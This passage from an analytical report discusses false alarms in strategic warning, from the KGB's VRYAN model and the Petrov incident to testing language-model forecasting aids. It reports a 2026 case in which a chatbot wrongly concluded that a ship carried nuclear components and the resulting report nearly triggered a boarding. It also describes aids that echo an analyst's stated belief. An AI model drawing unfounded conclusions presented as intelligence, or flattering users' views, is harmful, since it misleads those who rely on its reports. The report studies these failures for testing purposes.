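The Dutch stopped responding to Oster's warnings after Germany postponed its attack many times, and the Israeli alert of spring 1973 may have had a similar effect. Those warnings came from people, and there is some evidence that people forgive software's mistakes less easily. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites experiments on forecasting by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost confidence in it faster than participants who saw a person make one. They often preferred the human forecaster even after watching the algorithm do better.

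Those experiments suggest that users would stop heeding an aid early if it raised 52 false alarms in 20 years, although the experiments were not about military warning. Some loss of trust would be reasonable, but false alarms are only weak evidence that an aid is poor. The first 20 alarms from the lenient aid described above have a 70 per cent chance of all being false, compared with about 98 per cent for a useless aid that raises alarms at random. After 20 false alarms in a row, an officer who first thought the aid equally likely to be good or useless should therefore lower the probability that it is good only from 50 to about 42 per cent. But many officers would probably have stopped heeding it by then.

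Decision aids can also raise false alarms. Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, the crews of American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft because they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. The crews had the final decision on whether to fire. According to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot operators.

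These findings need not conflict. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that users tend to overestimate a new technology at first, then may underestimate it after it disappoints them, even though it has improved. A warning staff might therefore overreact to an aid's first alarms and ignore its later ones. Ignoring the later alarms would be especially unfortunate if developers had used the early mistakes to correct the aid.

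Staff may also begin to discount an aid's alarms but still assume that nothing is wrong when it gives none. In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe, people with a good but imperfect automated aid tended to miss problems it had not pointed out. A warning staff that did both would benefit little from the aid's correct alarms and would still suffer from its misses.

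### VRYAN

Some false alarms last for years because a model rests on a mistaken premise. In the 1970s the Soviet KGB developed a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", to warn of an American nuclear attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes the model in its 1990 report on the "war scare", the Soviet fear of such an attack in the early 1980s.

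The VRYAN computer program scored the Soviet Union's combined power against that of the United States, which it fixed at 100. Its database held about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

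| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The calculated level in 1984 |
| 40 | The danger line |

The Politburo, the country's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month. KGB officers had at first hoped that technical progress would improve the Soviet position, but the scores got worse. If the score had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage in the board's report mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling that low, but the deletions hide who expected it.

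The score measured only relative strength. The KGB treated a low score as a warning of attack because it assumed that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively superior. Without that assumption, a score of 45 would have meant only that the Soviet Union was falling behind. If American power had grown by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, the Soviet score would have fallen from 60, which was safe, to 45, which was nearly dangerous. This would have happened even if all the growth had come from civilian industry and nobody in Washington had considered an attack.

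VRYAN's calculations assumed that a large enough American lead would make an attack on the Soviet Union likely. The United States did not attack between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against that assumption. But this evidence could not have corrected VRYAN's score, because the calculations took the assumption as given. More data on coal or currency reserves would have made the score more precise, but no better as evidence that an attack was likely.

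VRYAN was not machine-learned. Experts chose its elements and their weights, and there had been no nuclear surprise attacks from which a program could have learned the weights. There are still no such attacks to train on, so, as Horowitz points out, developers would have to train a nuclear warning model on simulated ones. Someone must decide when the simulated enemy attacks. If it attacks whenever it is stronger, the model will learn the KGB's premise from the simulations.

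### How much VRYAN mattered

Nobody knows how much the scores influenced Soviet policy. The advisory board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any contingency plans on them, and the model was apparently not tied to military operations. The board speculated that a computer model appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

A KGB computer model may have contributed to a Soviet intelligence alert in 1981. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study (Fischer, 1997), reports that the KGB used the program early that year to prepare a forecast that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. In May, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began a joint search for signs of it, under the name RYAN. Fischer thinks the forecast did not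 justify such an urgent response, but he acknowledges that it remains unclear what set off the alert.

The search itself could have generated false alarms. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses East German secret police files on the programme. Officers abroad had tasks that included checking the level of supplies in blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. The paper cites Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, who said that these officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow was alarmed by the reports it had requested and asked for more.

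By 1986 the catalogue listed 292 indicators, of which the East Germans could watch 226 at least partly. Fischer found no sign in the files that anyone had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would amount to a warning. If each of the 226 appeared by coincidence in one month in 20, about 11 would appear in an ordinary month, and an officer looking for a pattern could easily find one. The East German files contain a passing reference to false conclusions about the enemy's intentions, but the two services apparently never dealt with the problem fully.

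Some of the indicators were also poor evidence of a nuclear strike. The lists included the mass slaughter of cattle and the stockpiling of oil, which would make sense before a long war but not necessarily before an attack by missiles that were already on alert. Fischer suggests that the planners drew on memories of the German invasion of 1941 and on the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war. The KGB and the East Germans knew in detail how NATO planned to detect and respond to a Soviet attack, but this did not reassure them, because they decided that NATO could also use the same procedures in an attack of its own.

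### Was the war scare real?

The most disputed episode came in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. In a 1997 study, Fischer agreed with the advisory board that the Soviet fear of an attack was genuine.

Fischer later became more cautious. After reading the East German files, he wrote that the stark tone of the KGB cables had mesmerised most commentators, especially himself. In May 1981, the month Andropov launched RYAN, he told the East German security minister privately that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. At a Politburo meeting two years later, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko thought the United States would not dare use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. The last chairman of the KGB dismissed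 RYAN as window dressing, made up mainly of regular reports that no country was about to attack.

The historian Simon Miles went further in a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using Warsaw Pact archives to argue that RYAN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer and that the Pact's observers watched the exercise fairly calmly. The files that Schaefer and colleagues analyse support part of this, since East Germany did not begin systematic collection for RYAN until 1985.

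On balance, the evidence that VRYAN nearly caused a war is weak. Its score never reached the danger line in the years the board describes, and leaders who received the reports expressed more moderate views in private. The case is better evidence that a premise built into a model can turn an economic decline into a military warning, as VRYAN's did whether or not the Politburo took the result seriously.

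### Alarms from missile sensors

Missile warning systems can also raise false alarms, and these leave minutes for a decision instead of months. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected any missiles.

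On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American screens to show missiles again, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the number of missiles changed erratically and differed between command posts. The sensors had again detected no missiles.

The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system Oko indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed, and the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, according to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green. He correctly reported to his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

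The Americans stopped their alarms by consulting a separate source. Such a check is powerful if the two sources err independently. Suppose a second aid is as accurate as the lenient one in the opening example. If both raise an alarm, the chance of attack rises from 1.8 to about 24 per cent; if only the first does, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. In 1979 and 1980 the error lay in the computers and communications between the sensors and the screens, so officers could expose it by checking the sensors directly.

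Petrov had to rely more on judgement. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. That was sensible, but it was also a conception of how the enemy would behave, like the belief in 1962 that Moscow would not put missiles in Cuba. An attacker who knew of it could have exploited it by starting with a few missiles. The base rate was a better reason to reject the alarm. On invented but plausible figures, if a new satellite system raises one such false alarm in ten years and the chance of an American first strike is 1 in 1,000 each year, an alarm is true about 1 per cent of the time, so even Petrov's 50/50 estimate was far too high.

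Horowitz writes that war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, which is more careful than the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war. His superiors would still have had to believe the report, and political leaders would have had to order a launch. But according to the advisory board, Soviet leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to decide after an attack was confirmed, so they would have had little time to find the mistake themselves.

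### A false report from a language model

Language-model assistants can raise false alarms even though they have no sensor or alarm threshold. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated across the US military.

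American forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after they checked the report and found the chatbot's mistake. One of the four anonymous sources said the report had "almost started a war". It is uncertain how close the two countries came to fighting, because nobody knows what China would have done.

The false report concerned a cargo, but the same process could produce a false warning of attack. A chatbot drew the wrong conclusion from fragments, and a second use of AI put that conclusion in the usual format. It then looked like ordinary, checked intelligence, and readers could not see that it came from one chatbot's reading. An analyst might have made the same mistake, but a reader could at least have asked how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

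A language model also has no fixed rate of false alarms that an officer can look up, because the rate depends on what analysts ask, which reports they supply and how they word the question. Even a model that made only one mistake per 10,000 questions would produce about one false report a day in an organisation that asked 10,000 questions a day. Lillis and Cohen report that the American government has no common standard for verifying the output, and that one of their sources knew of other such errors in the intelligence agencies.

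### How a precaution can become a threat

The danger of acting on a false warning depends on whether the adversary notices the response. The lenient aid in the opening example saves an average of 1.8 units per alert and costs 1, a gain of about 0.8. If more than about one false alert in 130 frightened the adversary into a war with a loss of 100 units, the government would be better off ignoring the aid. For a nuclear war with a loss of 10,000 units, the threshold would be about one in 13,000. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, so a government cannot assume that a precaution has a low expected loss just because the soldiers' pay and fuel are cheap.

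RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, cites China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, when other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether China was sending a political message or preparing to fight. An AI system could have reported the movements faster without resolving that uncertainty. If a government responds to a warning by moving forces, the adversary may think it is preparing to attack and move its own. Both governments then face a real build-up, even if the first warning was mistaken.

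The commentary proposes that before officials act on an AI warning, they ask whether others will see the response, whether the government can reverse it, whether it will create commitments that are hard to withdraw, and whether it will narrow later options before they understand what is happening. Checking a satellite image or waking a duty officer would do well on all four counts. Moving an armoured division to the border would not, although it might be the only effective precaution if the warning were true. The Israelis could have alerted their border posts on the night of 6 October 2023 with little risk of provoking Hamas, so their decision was easier than it would be between two nuclear powers.

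During Able Archer, American officers saw evidence that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert and did nothing in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought they were right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet activity might mean. If Soviet commanders really were afraid, an American alert could have confirmed their fear. No threshold for raising an alert could have removed both this risk and the risk of a disastrous failure to respond to an imminent Soviet strike.

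A false warning is more dangerous when a government believes it would lose the ability to retaliate if it waited. In the early 1980s, according to the board, only 15 to 18 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were usually at sea, and none of the long-range bombers were on runway alert. Soviet doctrine also favoured striking first when a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent. A Soviet leader therefore had more reason to act at once on a doubtful warning than a leader whose forces could absorb an attack and still respond. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to AI. He expects governments to take more risks with automation the less confident they are in their ability to retaliate.

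### Whether better sensing calms a crisis

Recent writers disagree about whether AI would make such mistakes more common. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that countries are bringing AI into nuclear systems before they have adequate safeguards, and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

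Others think AI could prevent some false alarms. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track missiles, and that AI could improve how they process and verify the information. In 1980, for example, a program that compared the screens with the sensors could have reported at once that they disagreed. It would not have needed examples of nuclear attacks to do this.

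Horowitz writes that an AI warning system could make mistakes, and that an adversary could deceive it with false signals. But if it recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think, and might be less likely to order a hasty strike after a false warning. He also notes that tired or badly trained people make mistakes too, and that armed forces have good reasons to test their systems and keep control of their nuclear weapons. He concludes that AI is too new in this field to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect.

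The advisory board estimates that Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles before the early 1980s. By 1983, new radars and launch-detection satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes, giving Soviet leaders more time to confirm an attack, consult and send orders. The more sensitive equipment was also a new source of error, since one of the satellite systems gave Petrov the false alarm.

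Soviet planners thought they lost part of the gain in late 1983, when NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. They believed the missiles could reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning, but the board notes that the range was too short. Better sensors would not have corrected this mistake, though more accurate intelligence on the missile might have made the planners less anxious.

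Better sensing can also calm a crisis by showing what an adversary is not doing. In November 1983, a Soviet aid that tracked American bombers and submarines might have shown most of them behaving normally, which would have been evidence that Able Archer was only an exercise. The same reassurance could be dangerous before a real surprise attack, because the attacker would try to keep the tracked forces looking normal.

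The value of faster detection also depends on how people use the time it saves. Leaders could spend the extra minutes consulting a second sensor or telephoning the other government, but they could also spend them preparing a launch. Horowitz worries that governments might come to trust an AI warning system so completely that they reduce the number of watch officers or remove them from the process. There might then be nobody like Petrov to doubt the alarm.

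## How to test an aid before a crisis

An officer who receives an alarm needs to know how often the aid has been wrong, and a government can measure much of that in peacetime. It should test the aid for three failures: dismissing an unusual signal, reinforcing a belief that analysts already hold, and raising too many false alarms.

A sensible programme tests the aid first on past crises, then with controlled changes to its input, and finally with live forecasts that nobody acts on. The table lists the steps in order. Intelligence agencies may have done more in secret than the last column shows.

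| Step | Failure it mainly exposes | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past surprises | Dismissed signals | Partial examples |
| Replay tense periods that ended quietly | False alarms | Partial examples |
| Insert one strong contrary report | Dismissed signals | Related tests of how models revise forecasts |
| State the analyst's belief | Hardened beliefs | Experiments on other tasks |
| Raise the baseline slowly | Dismissed signals | Tests of detectors on other data |
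| Remove a source | Dismissed signals, hardened beliefs | Related tests on financial text |
| Run the aid live, unseen by decision-makers | False alarms | Common for public forecasting questions, apparently not for intelligence files |

### Choosing cases and rebuilding the files

An aid that always raised the alarm would catch every surprise, so testers also need tense periods that ended quietly. They need at least as many of these as surprises, and each should resemble one of the surprises. For example, Egypt's build-up in spring 1973 can be matched with the one that October, and Russia's massing of troops in spring 2021 with its build-up before the invasion of Ukraine.

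Existing studies offer few quiet cases, in which no attack came. Ikani observes that research on warning concentrates on single failures, while successes are less visible and often stay classified. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, argues that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. That count probably leaves out attacks that planners dropped when the target began to prepare. Because attacks can be dropped in this way, testers cannot always tell whether a quiet period was harmless or a warning had worked. Historians should exclude the doubtful cases before anyone sees the aid's scores.

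Testers then rebuild the file for each week. A report belongs in the week when it reached the analysts, which may be long after the event it describes. The Japanese naval messages that nobody read until 1945 would go into the 1941 file as unreadable text. Testers also need the figures as they stood that week, because people revise them later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 changed its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers. Estimates of an adversary's tanks may have been revised too.

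Testers must also choose the alarm threshold before they see any results. Suppose a useless aid raises the alarm at random in half of all cases. It would catch at least 8 of 10 surprises only about 5 per cent of the time. But if testers tried 20 such settings, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one caught 8 or more would be about two in three.

The closest published hindcast seems to be Kern, Gustafson and Hansen's *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*. They used software to search declassified US State Department cables from the 1970s for unusual messages and changes in pattern over time. They compared the cables sent before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iranian Revolution with those from earlier periods that count as intelligence successes. They challenge the common assumption that warning signs are always available before a failure.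 If a file contained no usable sign of the attack, a miss would be a failure of collection rather than of the aid.

### How later information gets into a hindcast

Archives rarely preserve a file as the analysts saw it. After a disaster, investigators collect the reports that turned out to matter, and officials may throw away the routine ones. If an archive of the Cuban crisis had kept all eight reports that the CIA later linked to the missiles but only 100 of the thousand or so others, those eight would make up more than 7 per cent of the file instead of less than 1 per cent. Testers can add routine reports from other weeks, although these may lack the false leads of a real crisis. Agencies would do better to start saving a complete copy of each week's file now.

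The question can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the testers are using only questions settled by 2025 can tell that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the items in one published set of forecasting questions and at least 10 per cent in another. "Will Egypt attack in October 1973?" also hints at the answer, because hardly anyone writes that question about an uneventful month. Testers should therefore ask the same question every week about every adversary.

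An aid that can search the web also brings in later information through its searches. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected 393 settled questions from a forecasting site and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page still contained important later information, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. A 2016 article on North Korean missiles had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

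These leaks made a language model look much better than it was. Its average squared error was 0.108 when given the pages with strong leaks and 0.242 when given only clean ones. Always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The comparison used 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

Stricter filters reduce leaks but do not eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, reports that 137 of 10,000 filtered search results still stated a fact from after the cut-off date. If an aid read 50 such results for each forecast, there would be about an even chance that at least one contained a leak. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved, dated copies of the web instead.

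### What a language model already knows

Developers can fairly easily keep knowledge of a crisis's outcome out of a forecasting model or an anomaly detector by retraining it on data from before the crisis, though they may still choose its inputs with hindsight. This is harder with a language model, because its training data probably includes many accounts of Pearl Harbor.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions. The models did much better on questions whose answers they had probably seen in training than on questions about events after their training ended. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 shrank this advantage by 48 per cent on average, but by only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily reported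 events is harder to suppress, and surprise attacks are among the most heavily reported events.

Reading the model's stated reasoning does not solve the problem. The models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, yet they kept a larger advantage than the others. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result gives no reason to expect that more capable ones will disregard later events when instructed to.

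*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows why even a faint memory of the outcome matters. Suppose a forecast made without that memory would put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, and the attack took place. If memory moves the forecast by a fraction *w* of the distance to the truth, the squared error falls by a share *w*(2 − *w*). If *w* is one half, the forecast rises to 52.5 per cent and the error falls by three-quarters. If *w* is only one tenth, the forecast still rises to 14.5 per cent, enough to trigger an alarm set at 10 per cent.

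To test this, researchers trained two copies of a language model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. One document stating the outcome of each question reduced the squared error by about 0.01, and 64 reduced it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the benefit was 13 times as large on the hardest questions as on the easiest, although it was smaller than the formula predicted for the hardest. Surprise attacks are hard to forecast and heavily reported afterwards, so a hindcast, which tests a model on past events, overstates the model's skill most on questions of this kind.

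Developers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie found this check unreliable. Four of five leading models failed it on questions whose answers none of them could have seen, probably because their general knowledge was fresher for the earlier questions. With better methods, the researchers found one clear sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5, and no significant leakage in the other models, though their tests could have missed smaller effects.

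### Hiding the outcome from the model

The simplest remedy is to use only crises that happened after the model's training data ended. Developers usually publish that cut-off date, but it is often uncertain. For Claude 3 Opus, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that the developer's date was August 2023, the model's own output gave 2021, and the benchmark detected drops in the model's knowledge at April and August 2023. Paleka and colleagues consider it safe to use events after a model's release date. But an agency that wants the newest model would then have few crises to test it on, and perhaps no surprises.

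Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested five models in this way on the war that began with the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. At each moment the models received only earlier news from 12 outlets, with its repetition and contradictions left in. On the eve of the strikes, the models recognised that war was close. But when asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 concluded that the military build-up had gone too far for either.

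This is useful evidence about how models handle a noisy file, but it is not a full hindcast of a surprise. The danger was already public, and the researchers chose the moments after learning which ones had mattered. The test also included no comparable crisis that ended quietly, so a model that always predicted escalation could have done well.

A second remedy is to change the names, dates and places in an old file. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a study of economic forecasting, cites earlier work in which this kind of masking did not stop models from recalling past figures. A model could probably still identify the 1973 war from a file about two armies, a canal and a holy day, even with the countries renamed. Testers can check for this by asking the model to name the crisis before they run the test.

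Even if a model recognises past data, memory may not have improved its forecasts. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), the model could often work out past values of a consumer confidence index from undated information, but its forecasts did not follow the errors in its memory. For the largest monthly changes, the forecasts beat a simple rule by a wider margin in months the model could not recall than in months it could.

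Masking also removes useful information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used a language model to predict credit-rating cuts from transcripts of companies' conference calls. The model predicted better from the original text than from masked text, even for calls held after its training ended. A plan to lay off 10,000 workers may mean distress at a failing retailer but good management at a profitable technology company. Similarly, moving two divisions means something different in Luxembourg than in China, so an aid that missed an attack in a masked file might have caught it in the original.

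The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before a given date. SourceForge's *history llms* page describes a project that builds such "time-locked" models. The project's Ranke-4B models have cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of a similar Polish model. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. Testers could give such a model the file for Pearl Harbor. For recent crises, they could use ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

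Even these models can contain knowledge from after their cutoff dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that Talkie correctly identified the American president of 1936. Old texts can contain modern notes and library stamps, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that AI programs that read scanned pages may add modern facts. Training the model to answer questions can also introduce later knowledge, because modern models usually write the examples. Luo and colleagues checked their own model by measuring the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913, whereas a modern model's results changed little with the date.

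Date-limited models are also weak. On a test that asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, Talkie scored 49.8 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent for a modern model less than a third of its size. If Talkie failed to foresee Pearl Harbor, that would be little evidence of how a current assistant would do. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Talkie's developers want to learn how well such models predict the future, but no one appears to have published a hindcast of a surprise attack using one.

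### Changing one thing at a time

Controlled tests avoid much of this difficulty. Testers make two versions of a file that differ in one respect and compare the aid's forecasts. They can use last week's file, whose outcome is not in any model's training data, and they need not wait for an attack. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so testers should run each version many times and compare the averages.

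The first change is to insert one strong report that contradicts the rest of the file, such as an intercepted order to issue live ammunition. Before the test, experts estimate how much more likely such a report is before an attack than at other times. Suppose they say ten times, and the aid's original forecast is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. The forecast should then rise to odds of 10 to 19, or about 34 per cent. If it rises only to 7 per cent, the aid has given the report little weight. EvolveCast, a study cited by Li, Li and Zhou, found that language models usually revise their forecasts too little and inconsistently.

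Testers should also insert a striking but barely relevant report, since an aid that reacts to anything unusual will raise false alarms. In the study of the Iran war, Gemini 3.1 Flash gave Britain a moderate to high chance of joining, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it. Two other models gave more weight to the government's refusal to take part in the first strikes and to the lack of British warships in the Gulf.

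Testers can check whether an aid reinforces an analyst's beliefs by giving it the same file with three versions of a question. The first states no opinion, the second says the analyst expects an exercise, and the third says the analyst expects an attack. The forecast should barely change, because the opinion adds no evidence about the adversary. Testers should also compare which reports the aid mentions, since the sycophancy experiments showed that a true but one-sided selection of information can mislead. Running those experiments with warning files would be new.

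Next, testers add several artificial exercises to the earlier months and leave the final build-up as it was. An alarm that goes off without the exercises should still go off with them. The earlier calculation showed how a self-updating detector can fail this test. Language models may fail it for a different reason. NSPDI's *Testing Time*, a 13-model study published by the University of Virginia, found that many had trouble with the order of events. Such a model might read every monthly report correctly and still miss a slow rise.

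The last change is to remove a source. If all the satellite images disappear, the aid should report the gap, not lower its forecast as though the images had shown empty bases. Testers can also remove the analysts' own assessments and keep the underlying reports. If the forecast then changes a lot, the aid was mostly repeating what the analysts had written.

Wu and colleagues used a similar technique on their financial transcripts, making the model quote the passage behind each judgement so they could see what masking had changed. About 41 per cent of the lost accuracy came from cases where the model no longer quoted a passage or quoted a different one, and the rest from cases where it interpreted the same passage differently. Testers could make a warning aid quote passages in the same way.

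Inserted reports may look artificial, especially if one person writes them all, and a model may then treat them differently from real ones. Testers can reduce this problem by adapting real reports from other crises. Even a perfect result would show only that the aid responds to a strong signal, which a careful adversary may not leave.

### Running the aid unseen

Only forecasts of the real future are certain to contain no knowledge of the outcome, and Paleka and colleagues call them the gold standard. Public benchmarks already use such forecasts. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects forecasts of American economic statistics before the government releases them, and the VIEWS competition collected forecasts of future deaths in conflict.

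In a parallel run, the aid receives the agency's real reports and produces a forecast for each adversary every week. Testers store the forecasts where nobody can alter them and keep them from decision-makers and analysts. Decision-makers who acted on an alarm might change the outcome the testers want to score, and analysts who saw the forecasts might repeat them in reports that later go into the aid. The analysts should record their own forecasts at the same time so the agency can see what the aid adds to their judgement.

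Such a run measures false alarms well but may include no attack. Testers can add questions about smaller events, such as missile tests, call-ups of reservists and border closures. Within months, the results show whether events the aid rates at 20 per cent happen about one time in five. They are weaker evidence about surprise attacks, which adversaries try harder to hide.

Many forecasts may also depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who guesses the winner of an election, bases every other answer on that guess, and looks brilliant if it is right. Fifty forecasts about a single crisis can likewise be closer to one observation than to fifty.

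Secrecy becomes a problem if the aid raises a strong alarm, because the testers might have the only warning of a real attack. They could agree beforehand to send any forecast above a very high level to a named officer and then drop that case from the scores. Developers now replace models every few months, so a two-year record may describe a model no longer in use. Controlled tests take only days, so testers can repeat them for each new version.

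Zhang and Stadie found a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5 by comparing its answers about past events with forecasts that related models had made before those events. An agency that keeps its models' old forecasts could check later hindcasts in the same way.

### What small numbers allow

Even a clean test leaves great uncertainty when there are few surprises to replay. The table shows which true rates are consistent with a given result at the 95 per cent confidence level, assuming the cases are independent.

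| Result | True rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 surprises caught | 35% to 93% |
| 28 of 40 surprises caught | 53% to 83% |
| No false alarm in 50 quiet periods | 0% to 6% |
| No false alarm in 3,000 quiet periods | 0% to 0.1% |

An aid that catches only 35 per cent of surprises on average would catch 7 or more out of 10 about once in 40 tests. An aid that raises a false alarm in 6 per cent of quiet periods on average would raise none in 50 quiet periods about once in 20 tests.

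An aid that caught 7 of 10 surprises and raised no false alarm in 50 quiet weeks of testing could plausibly still catch only 35 per cent of attacks and raise false alarms in 6 per cent of quiet weeks. If an attack comes about once in 1,000 weeks, as in the earlier example, only about one in 170 of that aid's alarms would be correct. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 quiet weeks without an alarm, which is nearly six years of monitoring ten adversaries.

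Comparing two aids is just as difficult. Suppose one catches 7 of 10 surprises, and the other catches the same 7 and two more. If the aids were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that caught a case the other missed. The same aid would then catch both extra cases half the time, so the difference is very little evidence that the second aid is better.

### An invented test from start to verdict

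The following test is invented and smaller than a real one should be. An agency wants to know whether a language-model assistant can warn of attacks. The testers set the alarm threshold at 10 per cent and count a hit only if the alarm comes at least a week before the attack. Historians choose six surprises and 12 tense periods that ended quietly.

The testers change the names in each file and ask the model which crisis the file describes. They set aside the two surprises and two quiet periods that it recognises. In the remaining files, the aid catches three of four surprises and raises a false alarm in one of ten quiet periods. It also raises the alarm for both of the surprises that were set aside, so if the testers had kept those, they would have reported that it caught five of six.

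They then make four controlled changes to recent files.

| Change | Pass mark set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a report ten times as likely before an attack | Odds rise at least fivefold | Pass: 5% to 24% |
| Add "I think this is an exercise" | Forecast moves by no more than 2 points | Fail: 12% to 6% |
| Add four earlier exercises | Alarm still goes off | Pass |
| Remove the satellite images | Forecast does not fall | Fail: 12% to 7% |

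Either failure would have suppressed a warning. The developers add a program that deletes the analyst's opinion from the question and withholds the forecast when a major source is missing. The testers then repeat the controlled changes on new files, in case the fix works only on the old ones, and the aid passes. The hindcasts give the same results as before.

The aid then makes weekly forecasts for six adversaries over 26 weeks, 156 in all, which are kept hidden. Nobody attacks, and the aid raises two false alarms. Its true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.2 to 4.6 per cent a week for each adversary, and the range would be wider if the weeks were not independent. Because there were no attacks, the live run can't show how often the aid would detect one. It detected three out of four in the hindcasts, which fits any true detection rate from about 19 to 99 per cent.

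The agency decides that an alarm may prompt an analyst to recheck the file but may not by itself put forces on alert. Because the aid might miss most surprises, nobody may cite the absence of an alarm as evidence of peace. At the alarm rate seen so far, the analysts will have about four extra files to check each year.

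## Oversight that would show an aid failing

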